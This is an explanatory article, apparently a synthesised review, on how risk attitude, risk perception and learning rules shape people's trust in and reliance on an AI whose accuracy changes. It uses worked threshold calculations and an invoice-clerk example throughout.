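# Risk perception, risk propensity and trust in AI whose accuracy changes

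## What trust calibration, risk perception and risk propensity mean

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to judge how far to rely on it. Researchers studied the same judgement in pilots and factory operators for decades before they turned to AI. Trust calibration is their term for how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. The terms risk perception and risk propensity come from research on how managers make decisions. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how serious a bad outcome is in a given situation. Risk propensity, also called risk tolerance, is a person's general tendency to take or avoid risks. Both may affect what people do when an AI's accuracy changes while they are using it.

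Suppose a clerk handles 100 supplier invoices a month and an AI marks each one "pay" or "query". Last month the AI marked 90 correctly. Then the software company replaced the model without telling anyone, and this month the AI marked 70 correctly. The share it gets right is its accuracy, which studies of automation call reliability. The clerk's trust is an attitude, the expectation that the AI will help her when she can't be sure of the outcome and could lose by it. Her reliance is what she does, such as following the AI's mark or leaving a whole batch unchecked. She over-relies if she follows the AI when she would have done better without it, and under-relies if she overrules or ignores it when she would have done better to follow it.

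Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defined trust in much this way, and their definition is still the most common in research on AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). Because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do. Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway, as Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. The paper criticises studies that measure trust by the share of AI-written code a developer accepts, since a deadline can raise that share without changing the developer's opinion of the tool.

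### Calibration, resolution and temporal specificity

Lee and See used several measures of fit between trust and capability to describe how misplaced trust or distrust in automation can lead to accidents and waste. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and eventually ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

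We can treat the clerk's trust as her estimate of the AI's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, though real trust also involves feeling. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. If her trust was 90 last month, she was well calibrated, and if it is still 90, she now trusts the AI too much. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a 20-point fall in accuracy changes her trust by only three points, her resolution is poor.

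Temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, is the property of trust that matters most when an AI's accuracy changes. When it is low, trust reflects only the AI's long-run capability. If the AI is 90% accurate in the first month and 70% accurate in the second, a clerk whose trust stays at 80% is too wary in the first month and too trusting in the second. A researcher who averaged over both months would still call her well calibrated. Trust can also be specific to a function, as when the clerk trusts the AI with printed invoices but not with handwritten ones.

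People seem to differ in how much their trust changes with the automation's capability. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed a good deal, while other people's hardly changed.

### Three ways accuracy can move

The clerk never observes accuracy itself. She sees right and wrong answers, one at a time, and has to infer what lies behind them.

The drop in her AI's accuracy from 90% to 70% is a lasting shift, which means accuracy will stay at 70% until something else changes. Last month's record is now misleading, and she would do well to discard it. Such a shift can happen even if the model stays the same. For example, the model might do worse from the day all her suppliers began sending blurred scans.

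Accuracy could fall between the same two points in a gradual trend. At two percentage points a month, the fall would take ten months, and she could not detect it from any single month's results, because even an AI with a constant accuracy of 90% will score anywhere from about 84 to 96 out of 100 in most months. Old results would become less informative slowly, and she would have to compare distant months to notice the change.

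An AI can make a run of errors by chance, without any change in its accuracy. An AI that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will make three or more mistakes in about 7% of batches of ten. Over 100 invoices, it has roughly a 60% chance of making two mistakes in a row at least once. So a clerk who has seen seven right answers out of ten has only weak grounds for thinking that the AI got worse, whereas 70 out of 100 is practically impossible if its accuracy is still 90%.

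High temporal specificity is therefore easy to confuse with overreacting to chance errors. An AI can make several errors in a row by chance while its capability stays the same, and a person whose trust drops after each one is reacting to luck. The same quick reaction would serve her well after a lasting change in capability, but she cannot tell from the first few errors whether one has occurred.

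### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Experimenters usually measure over-reliance and under-reliance as two rates. Here are the clerk's 100 decisions from this month. The AI was right on 70 invoices and wrong on 30.

| | Clerk follows the AI | Clerk rejects the AI's mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| AI is wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that she followed, which was 18 of 30, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that she rejected, which was 7 of 70, or 10%. The rates have different denominators because the first covers only the invoices with wrong advice and the second only those with correct advice. Across all 100 invoices, she went wrong on 25 (18 + 7).

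Neither rate is enough to tell whether her general policy was good. Suppose she would get 80 invoices right working alone, all mistakes are equally bad and her time doesn't count. Last month, following the AI on every invoice would have given her 90 right answers. That was a better policy than working alone, even though it meant following all ten wrong marks, an over-reliance rate of 100%. This month the same policy would give her only 70 right answers, so she would do better alone, but the over-reliance rate would still be 100%. A single case of following a wrong answer is even weaker evidence about her policy, because she had no way of knowing at the time which marks were wrong.

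Her actual results in the table fall between those of the two policies. She was right 75 times, following 63 good marks and overruling 12 bad ones. That is more than the AI got right, but fewer than she could get right by herself.

There are also practical problems. Someone has to know the right answers, which is often harder in an office than in a laboratory. If the clerk would have marked an invoice "pay" anyway, her agreement with the AI doesn't show that she relied on it. Some experimenters therefore measure how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's.

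In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) judge reliance by comparing the likely outcomes with and without the AI. By that standard, a person can judge the AI accurately and still rely on it wrongly. They imagine a driver who has an accurate view of an outdated navigation system but follows it when the usual route would have been better. The driver may have too little confidence in finding the way alone, or may be averse to risk. In the second case, the verdict that the driver relied wrongly is open to dispute. It rests on the most likely outcome of each choice, but someone driving to an important meeting may reasonably care more about the worst outcome, so which choice is better depends partly on what the driver stands to lose.

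### Risk perception, risk propensity and trust propensity

Two clerks who agree that the AI is now right 70% of the time differ in risk perception if one believes the company can recover money it has paid out by mistake and the other believes it can't. If they also agree about the loss, but one is more willing to take the chance, they differ in risk propensity. Questionnaires can measure the two separately. People report their own tendency to take business risks on the scale described in UBC Sauder's *Business Risk Propensity Scale (BRPS)*, while a separate scale covers how risky they think a given act is.

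Trust propensity, a person's general tendency to trust, affects how much they trust an AI before it has any record. For example, one clerk may assume that new software will work while another assumes that it won't. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, treated trust propensity as a stable trait that sets how much a person trusts someone before learning anything about them. They contrasted it with the view of risk propensity in Sitkin and Pablo's (1992) *Reconceptualizing the Determinants of Risk Behavior*, where it varies more with the situation and depends partly on how a person's earlier risks turned out. Evidence on the stability of risk propensity is mixed. Thompson (2015), in *Supply Chain Managers and Risk Behavior*, cites one study that found some people consistently sought or avoided risk, and other studies in which the same person's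 tendency changed with the possible gains and losses.

If Sitkin and Pablo are right about past outcomes, a string of harmful AI errors could both lower the clerk's trust in this AI and make her more cautious about risks in general. An observer who saw only that she had stopped following the AI could not tell these two effects apart.

A trusting disposition is also a poor predictor of over-reliance. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people monitored an automated system. When the system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, and left the idea for others to test. The result cannot show how either group would have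 coped if reliability had changed.

People also differ in their beliefs about machines in general. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola) discusses "all-or-none thinking", the belief that a person should abandon a machine once it makes an error. Someone who thinks this way would give up a 90% accurate AI at its first mistake, even if they readily took risks in other matters.

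### Weighing trust against risk

Mayer and colleagues proposed a model of how trust leads to action among co-workers, managers and subordinates. In the model, a person's trust depends on their trust propensity and their view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The person takes a risk, such as handing an important account to an employee, if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, and otherwise holds back. The outcome then changes their view of the other party, and so how much they trust that party next time.

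The model explains how the clerk can trust the AI equally on a £50 invoice and a £50,000 one, but check only the larger one by hand. In the model, she might stop relying on the AI either because it has become less accurate or because the invoices have become larger.

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust fits AI imperfectly because they meant it for parties who seem to act of their own will. They said that a farmer who plants crops in the hope of rain takes a risk without trusting the weather. Lee and See's definition has no such condition and explicitly covers automation. It also treats trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two models. In their account, a person weighs trust in Lee and See's sense against perceived risk, and the result is the intention to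 rely.

Mayer and colleagues limited perceived risk to gains and losses unrelated to the party a person is trusting. By their definition, the chance that the AI is wrong about an invoice is a matter of trust, and the size of the invoice is a matter of risk. Risk perception in the ordinary, wider sense covers both, so a fall in accuracy lowers the clerk's trust and also raises her perceived risk. A study that asks people "how risky is it to use this AI?" and "how much do you trust it?" may therefore be measuring the same belief twice. The model also has no common unit for judging whether trust exceeds risk. Putting that comparison into numbers requires a reliance threshold, which is the lowest accuracy at which a person prefers relying on the AI to the alternative.

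That comparison does not treat risk propensity separately, but Sitkin and Pablo made it central to their account of risky behaviour. They argued that earlier research was wrong to link single causes directly to risky behaviour, because most of those causes work through propensity or perception. A person's past outcomes, habits and liking for risk shape propensity. Familiarity with the problem, the way someone has framed it and the organisation's controls shape perception. Propensity and perception together shape the decision. Propensity also affects perception, so a cautious clerk may give more weight to the ways a payment could go wrong.

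Sitkin and Pablo held that risk propensity outweighs both the real features of a situation and the features a person perceives. The psychologist Elke Weber took nearly the opposite view in *Personality and risk taking*, arguing that people differ more in how much risk they see than in their willingness to take on the risk they see, and that personality has its effect mainly through perception. If Weber is right, the clerk's employer should be able to make clerks behave more alike by showing them all the AI's current accuracy and the true cost of a mistaken payment. Sitkin and Pablo's view implies that clerks shown the same figures would still make different choices.

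## How attitude to risk sets the accuracy a person demands

Two clerks who see the same figures for an AI can make different choices if one demands higher accuracy before relying on it. Economists typically use expected utility theory to work out how much accuracy a person should demand. In this theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and the person picks the option with the highest average utility.

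### The reliance threshold

Suppose someone can do a task in two ways. If she relies on an AI, she gets 100 points when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If she does the task herself, she gets a sure 60 points. Write p for the AI's accuracy, and u(win), u(loss) and u(safe) for the utilities of 100, 0 and 60 points. Relying has an expected utility of p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(loss). She should rely when this exceeds u(safe), which happens when p is above

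(u(safe) − u(loss)) / (u(win) − u(loss)).

This is her reliance threshold. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines a person as risk-neutral if she finds a gamble just as good as getting its average payout for certain. Her utility is the same as points, so her threshold is 60/100, or 60%. A risk-averse person prefers the certain payout to the gamble. If her utility is the square root of points, each extra point adds less than the one before. Her utilities for 0, 60 and 100 points are then 0, 7.75 and 10, so her threshold is 7.75/10, or 77.5%. A risk-seeker whose utility is the square of points has a threshold of 36%.

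The units of utility don't matter. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves her preferences the same (*Outside options and risk attitude*, 2025). Both changes also cancel out of the threshold.

Doctors have an older version of the formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the original model, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the points example, the benefit of relying on a correct AI instead of taking the safe option is 40 points and the harm of relying on a wrong one is 60, which again gives 60%. With square-root utility, the benefit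 is only 2.25 units and the harm is 7.75. The cautious person demands more accuracy because the 40 points above the safe option are worth so much less to her than the 60 below it.

Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, as it did for the clerk with the invoices. At 90%, both people rely on it. At 70%, the risk-neutral person still does, because relying earns her 70 points on average. The risk-averse person stops, because a 70% chance of 100 points is worth only as much to her as a sure 49. Both know the AI's accuracy exactly, so neither is miscalibrated, and each makes the best choice by her own values. An experimenter who counted only average points would still say the risk-averse person under-relies. Their attitudes to risk lead to different choices only when accuracy is between 60% and 77.5%; above that range both rely on the AI, and below it both stop.

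The 77.5% threshold applies only if she judges each task by itself. If she cares about her total over 100 tasks, and her utility is the square root of that total, good and bad luck largely cancel out and her threshold drops to about 60.1%. But luck cancels out only if the AI's errors are independent and its accuracy is steady. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be 90% or 34% accurate for the whole month. Its average accuracy is 62%, and she should turn it down, although she should accept an AI with a constant accuracy of 62%. A risk-averse person therefore has a reason to be wary of an AI whose accuracy might have changed, even if she gives it many tasks.

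### When attitude to risk stops mattering or works in reverse

In the first example, using the AI was the only gamble. The invoice clerk gets 80 out of 100 right when she works alone, so working alone is also a gamble for her. The accuracy thresholds then depend on the loss from each kind of mistake.

| Relying on the AI pays | Working alone pays | Threshold, risk-neutral | Threshold, square-root utility |
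|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if right, 0 if wrong | a sure 60 | 60% | 77.5% |
| 100 if right, 0 if wrong | 100 if right (80% of the time), 0 if wrong | 80% | 80% |
| 100 if right, 40 if wrong | 100 if right (80% of the time), 0 if wrong | 66.7% | 45.6% |

In the second row, a right answer pays 100 and a wrong answer pays 0, whether the answer comes from the person or the AI. Anyone who prefers 100 points to 0 should then follow whichever is more likely to be right, regardless of her attitude to risk. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) uses a similar model of AI-assisted lie detection, in which people switch from their own guess to the AI's if the AI is more accurate than they are.

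The second row also describes many laboratory tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores the person's own answer and the AI's by the same rule. If cautious people relied less on the AI in a right-or-wrong task scored this way, the utility of points could not be the reason. They might have a lower opinion of the AI or a higher opinion of themselves, so any measured correlation between risk attitude and reliance might reflect those opinions. The framework also measures misplaced reliance by how much payoff is lost. If the AI is 79% accurate and the clerk is 80% accurate, always following the AI is the wrong policy, but she loses only one point per invoice on average.

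Working alone usually takes more effort than accepting the AI's answer, which lowers the threshold. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) assigns a value of 1 to a correct decision, and subtracts β for a mistake and λ for the effort of solving the task oneself. A person who is right with probability a should accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If she is 80% accurate and λ is 0.1, her threshold is 75% when β is 1 and 79% when β is 9. Raising the penalty for mistakes moves the threshold towards her own accuracy but never past it, because the penalty applies to her mistakes too. But when the alternative is a sure 60 points, a larger penalty for the AI's mistakes can push the threshold as close to 100% as we like.

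Bansal and colleagues apply their threshold to the AI's confidence in each answer, so a change in its overall accuracy has no effect on the result if it comes only from cases the person will do herself. In one simulation on artificial data, they trained a simple classifier to maximise the expected utility of the person and the AI together. It scored higher on that measure than a classifier trained for accuracy, despite being 16.5 percentage points less accurate. On their four real-world datasets, however, the utility from actual right and wrong answers fell.

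In the third row of the table, caution has the opposite effect and lowers the accuracy a person should demand. The software company refunds part of the loss when its AI makes a mistake, so a wrong answer from the AI still pays 40, while a wrong answer from the clerk pays nothing. Because relying on the AI now protects against the worst outcome, a risk-averse person should accept an AI that is right less than half the time, while a risk-neutral person should require 66.7%. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) analyses the general problem. It compares the probability at which a person switches between two gambles when her utility flattens out as payouts grow, as the square root does, with the switching point for someone who compares average payouts.

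The best evidence for the reversal comes from medicine. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, point out that an effective treatment reduces risk because it prevents the harm of leaving a sick person untreated. A risk-averse decision-maker should therefore treat at a lower probability of disease than a risk-neutral one. Krieger and Mayrhofer (2012) tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*. The average treatment threshold was 29.3%, whereas risk-neutral people would have had a threshold of 50%. They attribute three quarters of the difference to risk aversion and the rest to prudence, an added readiness to protect oneself when the bad outcome carries further risks of its own. Their participants were choosing treatments and had no AI to rely on, but the structure of the choice is the same.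 Employers may therefore find that cautious staff are less likely than others to reject an AI, if those staff see their own judgement as the bigger risk.

### Attitude and perception in the same formula

Risk perception affects the decision through the person's beliefs about the odds and the loss. Suppose the AI in the earlier choice, where the alternative is a sure 60 points, is right 70% of the time. A risk-neutral person who thinks it is right only 55% of the time will turn it down. Another risk-neutral person knows the accuracy but wrongly believes that an error would cost her 50 points, when it would only leave her with none. Her threshold rises to 73%, so she turns the AI down too. The person with square-root utility also refuses, but without any mistaken beliefs.

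Correct figures would change the first two people's minds but not the third's. Weber disagrees with Sitkin and Pablo about whether people differ more in risk perception or in risk propensity, which is in effect a disagreement about which of these three kinds of person is the most common.

Asking people to choose between bets can separate belief from attitude. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) describes a method that uses a lottery whose tickets the person considers equally likely to win. A researcher could offer the clerk a choice between 100 points if the AI's next answer is right and 100 points if the winning ticket out of 100 is among the first 70. If she has no preference, she believes the AI is 70% accurate. Both bets have the same prizes, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice, as in the second row of the table. The method works even for people who treat probabilities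 as larger or smaller than they are, provided they treat equal probabilities equally. The researcher could then vary the number of winning tickets and ask her to choose between the lottery and a sure 60 points. The number at which she switches from the sure points to the lottery is her reliance threshold.

### How people treat a stated accuracy

People's choices depart from expected utility theory. Djulbegovic and colleagues say few doctors use the threshold model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. The best-known alternative to expected utility theory is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and give losses more weight than gains. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large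 ones.

Either feature can make someone look risk-averse. Suppose a person treats the sure 60 points as her starting point and counts losses about 2.3 times as heavily as gains. She will demand 77.5% accuracy from the AI, the same as the person with square-root utility, even though she values each extra point above 60 equally.

Underweighting a high accuracy has a similar effect. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a formula for the weight people give to each probability, and estimated how strongly people distort probabilities when they stand to gain. By that estimate, people treat an accuracy of 90% as if it were about 71%, and one of 10% as if it were about 19%. Someone who distorted probabilities this way but was otherwise risk-neutral would need an accuracy of about 79% before she gave up the sure 60 points.

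By this formula, a fall in an AI's accuracy from 100% to 90% would feel like a loss of 29 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 40% is twice as large but would feel like a loss of only 10. People should therefore react very strongly when a perfect AI becomes slightly imperfect and rather weakly when a mediocre one becomes bad.

Kamada and colleagues tested how people value an AI's stated accuracy, with samples of 91 and 20 participants. People undervalued high accuracy and overvalued low accuracy, as prospect theory predicts. In *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) had found the same pattern by reanalysing data from an earlier study of interfaces that offer suggestions or correct what the user enters. Users relied too much on inaccurate assistance and too little on accurate assistance. Kamada's second sample is small, but the evidence is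 stronger because two research groups found the pattern in different kinds of assistance. Stating the accuracy also makes the task easier than in everyday use, where people have to learn the accuracy from experience.

If people distort probabilities in a predictable way, a designer could distort the displayed figures in the opposite direction. For example, if people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the display would show an 80% chance as 90%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) tried this with predictions about rain and loan approvals. Correcting the model's probabilities to match how often events really happened made little difference to what people did. When the researchers then added the adjustment, which was based on prospect theory, participants' actions followed the model's predictions more closely, but their ratings of trust in the model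 did not change significantly. The adjusted figures are false, however, and anyone who took them at face value would rely on the model too much.

Whether people think of their pay as a gain or a loss may also affect how much they rely on AI, although expected utility theory, applied to the amount they end up with, predicts no such effect. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, let participants delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even after seeing that the AI did better. When poor performance took money away from a sum they already had, they delegated to both at similar rates. But *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, a 2024 laboratory experiment, found that loss aversion did not make people more willing to use an algorithm. Because the results conflict, an employer can't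 count on a change of wording to bring reliance to the right level.

In some models of automation use, people can switch later than a fixed threshold would suggest, because their preferences carry over from one decision to the next. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one by Gao and Lee in which each new preference is a mixture of the previous one and the current difference between the automation's perceived capability and the person's own. Suppose the clerk's preference starts at +10, because the AI is 90% accurate and she is 80% accurate. The AI then drops to 70%, she knows it at once, and the current difference makes up a fifth of each new preference. Leaving out random variation, she would still choose the AI three more times and switch at the fourth decision. She over-relies on the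 AI for those three decisions because of inertia, whatever her attitude to risk.

### Why people may prefer a more variable judge

When an AI produces a number, such as next month's sales, the size of its errors matters as well as how often it is right. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found diminishing sensitivity to such errors, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by two feels worse than going from off by ten to off by twelve.

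A person whose displeasure rises more slowly as errors get larger may prefer a less consistent forecaster. Suppose an AI's sales forecast is always off by 4 units, while a manager's is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The manager's average error is larger, at 5 units. But if the person's displeasure is the square root of the error, the AI causes 2 units of displeasure every time and the manager causes about 1.6 on average, so the person will choose the manager. In one experiment described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

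Dietvorst and Bharti then varied how predictable the outcome was. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, the algorithm became less likely to make a perfect forecast, and participants became more likely to choose themselves. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. That belief is hard to justify, since greater uncertainty lowers everyone's chance of a perfect forecast. The result therefore reflects both a preference for variable judges and a doubtful belief about oneself. It also suggests how a drop in accuracy could cause under-reliance. If sales become harder to predict, both the AI's and the manager's forecasts will get worse, but the manager may abandon the AI even though it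 is still the better forecaster.

These findings seem to contradict the earlier prediction that cautious people should prefer the AI when their own judgement is riskier. That prediction concerned utility over points or money, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti studied how people feel about error itself. A person can be cautious with money and still take risks for a chance at a perfect forecast. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, calls people risk-seeking over error in this sense. Across 16 further studies, he found that people put being right ahead of keeping their average error small, and that this affected their choices even when money was at stake. A questionnaire about financial risks could easily miss this tendency. In a task with only right and wrong answers, such as marking invoices "pay" or "query", errors do not differ in size, so diminishing sensitivity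 cannot apply.

Some people may judge an AI against a target instead of comparing it with the alternative. Chicago Booth reports another study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether an algorithm meets a target. A clerk with a target of 90% would stop using an AI whose accuracy fell from 91% to 88% and go back to doing the work herself, even though her own accuracy is 80%.

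## Why changing accuracy is hard to learn

A person can use a reliance threshold to decide whether to rely on an AI once she knows its accuracy. In everyday use, she has to estimate that accuracy from the right and wrong answers she has seen. If the accuracy may have changed, she also has to decide how much weight to give older answers. Researchers often describe this learning with one of two rules, which give similar estimates while accuracy stays the same but very different ones after it changes.

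### Two learning rules

Beta-Bernoulli updating suits an AI whose accuracy never changes. The person starts with a prior, her belief about the accuracy before she sees any answers, and the rule treats that prior as a number of imaginary past cases. A uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, counts as one right answer and one wrong one. Her estimate is then

(right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2).

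If the AI got 45 of its first 50 cases right, she puts its accuracy at 46/52, or 88.5%. She weighs all past cases equally, so her estimate is the same whether the five errors came in the first five cases or the last five.

The delta rule, also called the Rescorla-Wagner rule after the psychologists who proposed it, gives recent cases more weight. After each case the person moves her estimate part of the way towards the latest outcome:

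new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate sets how much each new outcome moves the estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 80% rises to 82% after a right answer and falls to 72% after a wrong one. The estimate is in effect a weighted average of past outcomes. At this learning rate, the newest outcome has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one ten cases before the newest about 3.5%.

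Beta-Bernoulli updating works like a delta rule whose learning rate keeps shrinking. The first answer moves the estimate a third of the way towards the outcome, but the 51st moves it only 1/53 of the way. Someone who updates this way therefore hardly reacts to a new error after seeing many cases. That is sensible if accuracy is constant, but it makes them slow to adjust when accuracy changes.

### The trade-off between lag and noise

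With a fixed learning rate, a person never stops reacting to luck, however long the AI's accuracy stays the same. If the accuracy is p and the learning rate is α, her estimate settles around p but goes on scattering, with a standard deviation of

√(α / (2 − α) × p × (1 − p)).

At a learning rate of 0.1, a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points when the AI is 90% accurate and 11 points when it is 50% accurate. A plain average of 19 cases would vary just as much, so seeing thousands of cases doesn't make her estimate any more precise than that. With Beta-Bernoulli updating, the standard deviation at 90% accuracy falls to 1.3 points after 500 cases.

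A lower learning rate reduces the scatter but makes her slower to notice a real change.

| Learning rate | Cases needed to cover half of a change | Scatter at 90% accuracy | Scatter at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7 points | 11 points |
| 0.3 | 2 | 13 points | 21 points |

*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates the lag with a fictional share whose price jumps from about $10 to about $20, perhaps after a court ruling. A learner with a fixed learning rate predicts the price well before the jump but poorly just after it.

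Scatter matters most to someone whose threshold is close to the AI's true accuracy. The cautious person from the earlier example requires 77.5%. If she uses a learning rate of 0.1 and currently estimates the AI's accuracy at 90%, two errors in a row lower her estimate to 73%, and she stops relying on the AI. Yet even an AI with a steady accuracy of 90% will probably make two errors in a row at some point in 100 cases. The risk-neutral person, who requires 60%, would stop only after four errors in a row.

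### Who reacts late to a change

Combining the two rules with the two thresholds gives a prediction about risk attitude and changing accuracy. In the earlier choice between a sure 60 points and an AI that earns 100 when it is right, the risk-neutral person's threshold is 60% and the cautious person's is about 77.5% (√0.6).

Suppose both people see 50 cases in which the AI is 90% accurate, and then its accuracy drops to 50%. They see the outcome of every case, including those they handle without the AI. To exclude chance, assume the AI is right in exactly 45 of the first 50 cases and exactly half of the later ones.

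If both people use Beta-Bernoulli updating with a uniform prior, their estimate n cases after the drop is (46 + 0.5n) / (52 + n). The cautious person stops relying on the AI after 21 cases, when the estimate falls below 77.5%, and the risk-neutral person stops after 149, when it falls below 60%. If they instead use the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 50%, the cautious person stops after 4 cases and the risk-neutral person after 14. The same method works for the opposite change, a rise from 50% to 90% accuracy after 50 cases.

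| Change in accuracy | Learning rule | Cautious person (threshold 77.5%) | Risk-neutral person (threshold 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | Beta-Bernoulli | stops after 21 cases | stops after 149 |
| 90% to 50% | Delta, rate 0.1 | stops after 4 | stops after 14 |
| 50% to 90% | Beta-Bernoulli | starts after 114 | starts after 18 |
| 50% to 90% | Delta, rate 0.1 | starts after 12 | starts after 3 |

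Under either rule, the estimate moves quickly at first, then slows as it nears the new accuracy, so it reaches a threshold close to that accuracy late. The risk-neutral person's threshold of 60% is close to 50%, and the cautious person's 77.5% is closer to 90%. Both rules therefore predict that risk-tolerant people will be late to stop using a failing AI and cautious people will be late to start using an improving one.

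These delays are mistakes by each person's own standards. Both thresholds lie between 50% and 90%, so both people would rely on the AI at 90% and avoid it at 50% if they knew its accuracy. The risk-neutral person who takes 149 cases to stop relying on the AI loses an average of 10 points per case, or 1,490 in total. The cautious person who takes 114 cases to start relying on it takes 60 points each time instead of a gamble she values as much as a sure 81.

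A longer good record makes the lag under Beta-Bernoulli updating much worse. After 500 cases at 90% accuracy, rather than 50 cases, the cautious person would take 227 cases to stop and the risk-neutral person 1,499. With the delta rule, they would still take 4 and 14.

These numbers follow from assumptions about payoffs and learning, not from observations of real people. If the alternative to the AI is the person's own judgement and a right answer earns the same reward either way, both people have the same threshold and the difference in timing disappears. If the AI's errors cost less than the person's own, as in the earlier example with a refund, the cautious person has the lower threshold. The prediction also assumes that both people learn at the same rate. A cautious person with a learning rate of 0.03, starting from an estimate of 90%, would stop after 13 cases, almost exactly when a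 risk-neutral person with a rate of 0.1 does. To test the prediction, a researcher would have to measure both how fast people learn and their attitude to risk.

### When feedback depends on use

People often see how well an AI does only when they use it. In that case, neither person in the example would find out that accuracy had risen from 50% to 90% unless someone told them or they tried the AI again, because neither was relying on it when it improved. Otherwise, they would wait indefinitely instead of for 114 and 18 cases.

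While the AI is still 50% accurate, the risk-neutral person gives up 10 points on average each time she tries it instead of taking the safe option. The cautious person values an even chance of 100 points the same as a sure 25, so she gives up the equivalent of 35 points per trial. She therefore has less reason to experiment and is more likely to miss the improvement.

Bad luck can have the same effect even when accuracy hasn't changed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and would never again sit on a cold one. People who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while those who underestimate it stay away and learn nothing more about it. If the cautious person stops using the AI after two errors in a row, with an estimate of 73%, her estimate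 will stay there even if the AI was 90% accurate all along. The risk-neutral person can get stuck in the same way, but only after a much rarer run of errors.

The bias can arise even if people don't give up after bad results but only sample less. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) imagines a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff was positive but only once more if it was not. The true mean payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs averaged +1, ten more trials bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If they averaged −1, one more trial brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but later trials dilute the bad ones less, so the final average is −0.14 on average and about 59% of learners end up below zero.

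Denrell proved a similar result for the delta rule. Ideal Bayesian reasoners, who allow for how little evidence they have, are right on average, but most end up too pessimistic when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions. So a clerk who uses an AI less after a poor first week may keep underrating it despite reasoning correctly.

The hot stove effect also makes risk attitude harder to measure. Denrell and March showed that learning from experience can lead people to avoid risky and new options, which an observer could easily mistake for risk aversion. A person who avoids an AI may be cautious by temperament, or may have had two bad cases at the start. Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning weakens this bias but keeps people longer with options that really are poor. A low learning rate therefore protects against abandoning a good AI too soon, but it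 prolongs reliance on one that has got worse.

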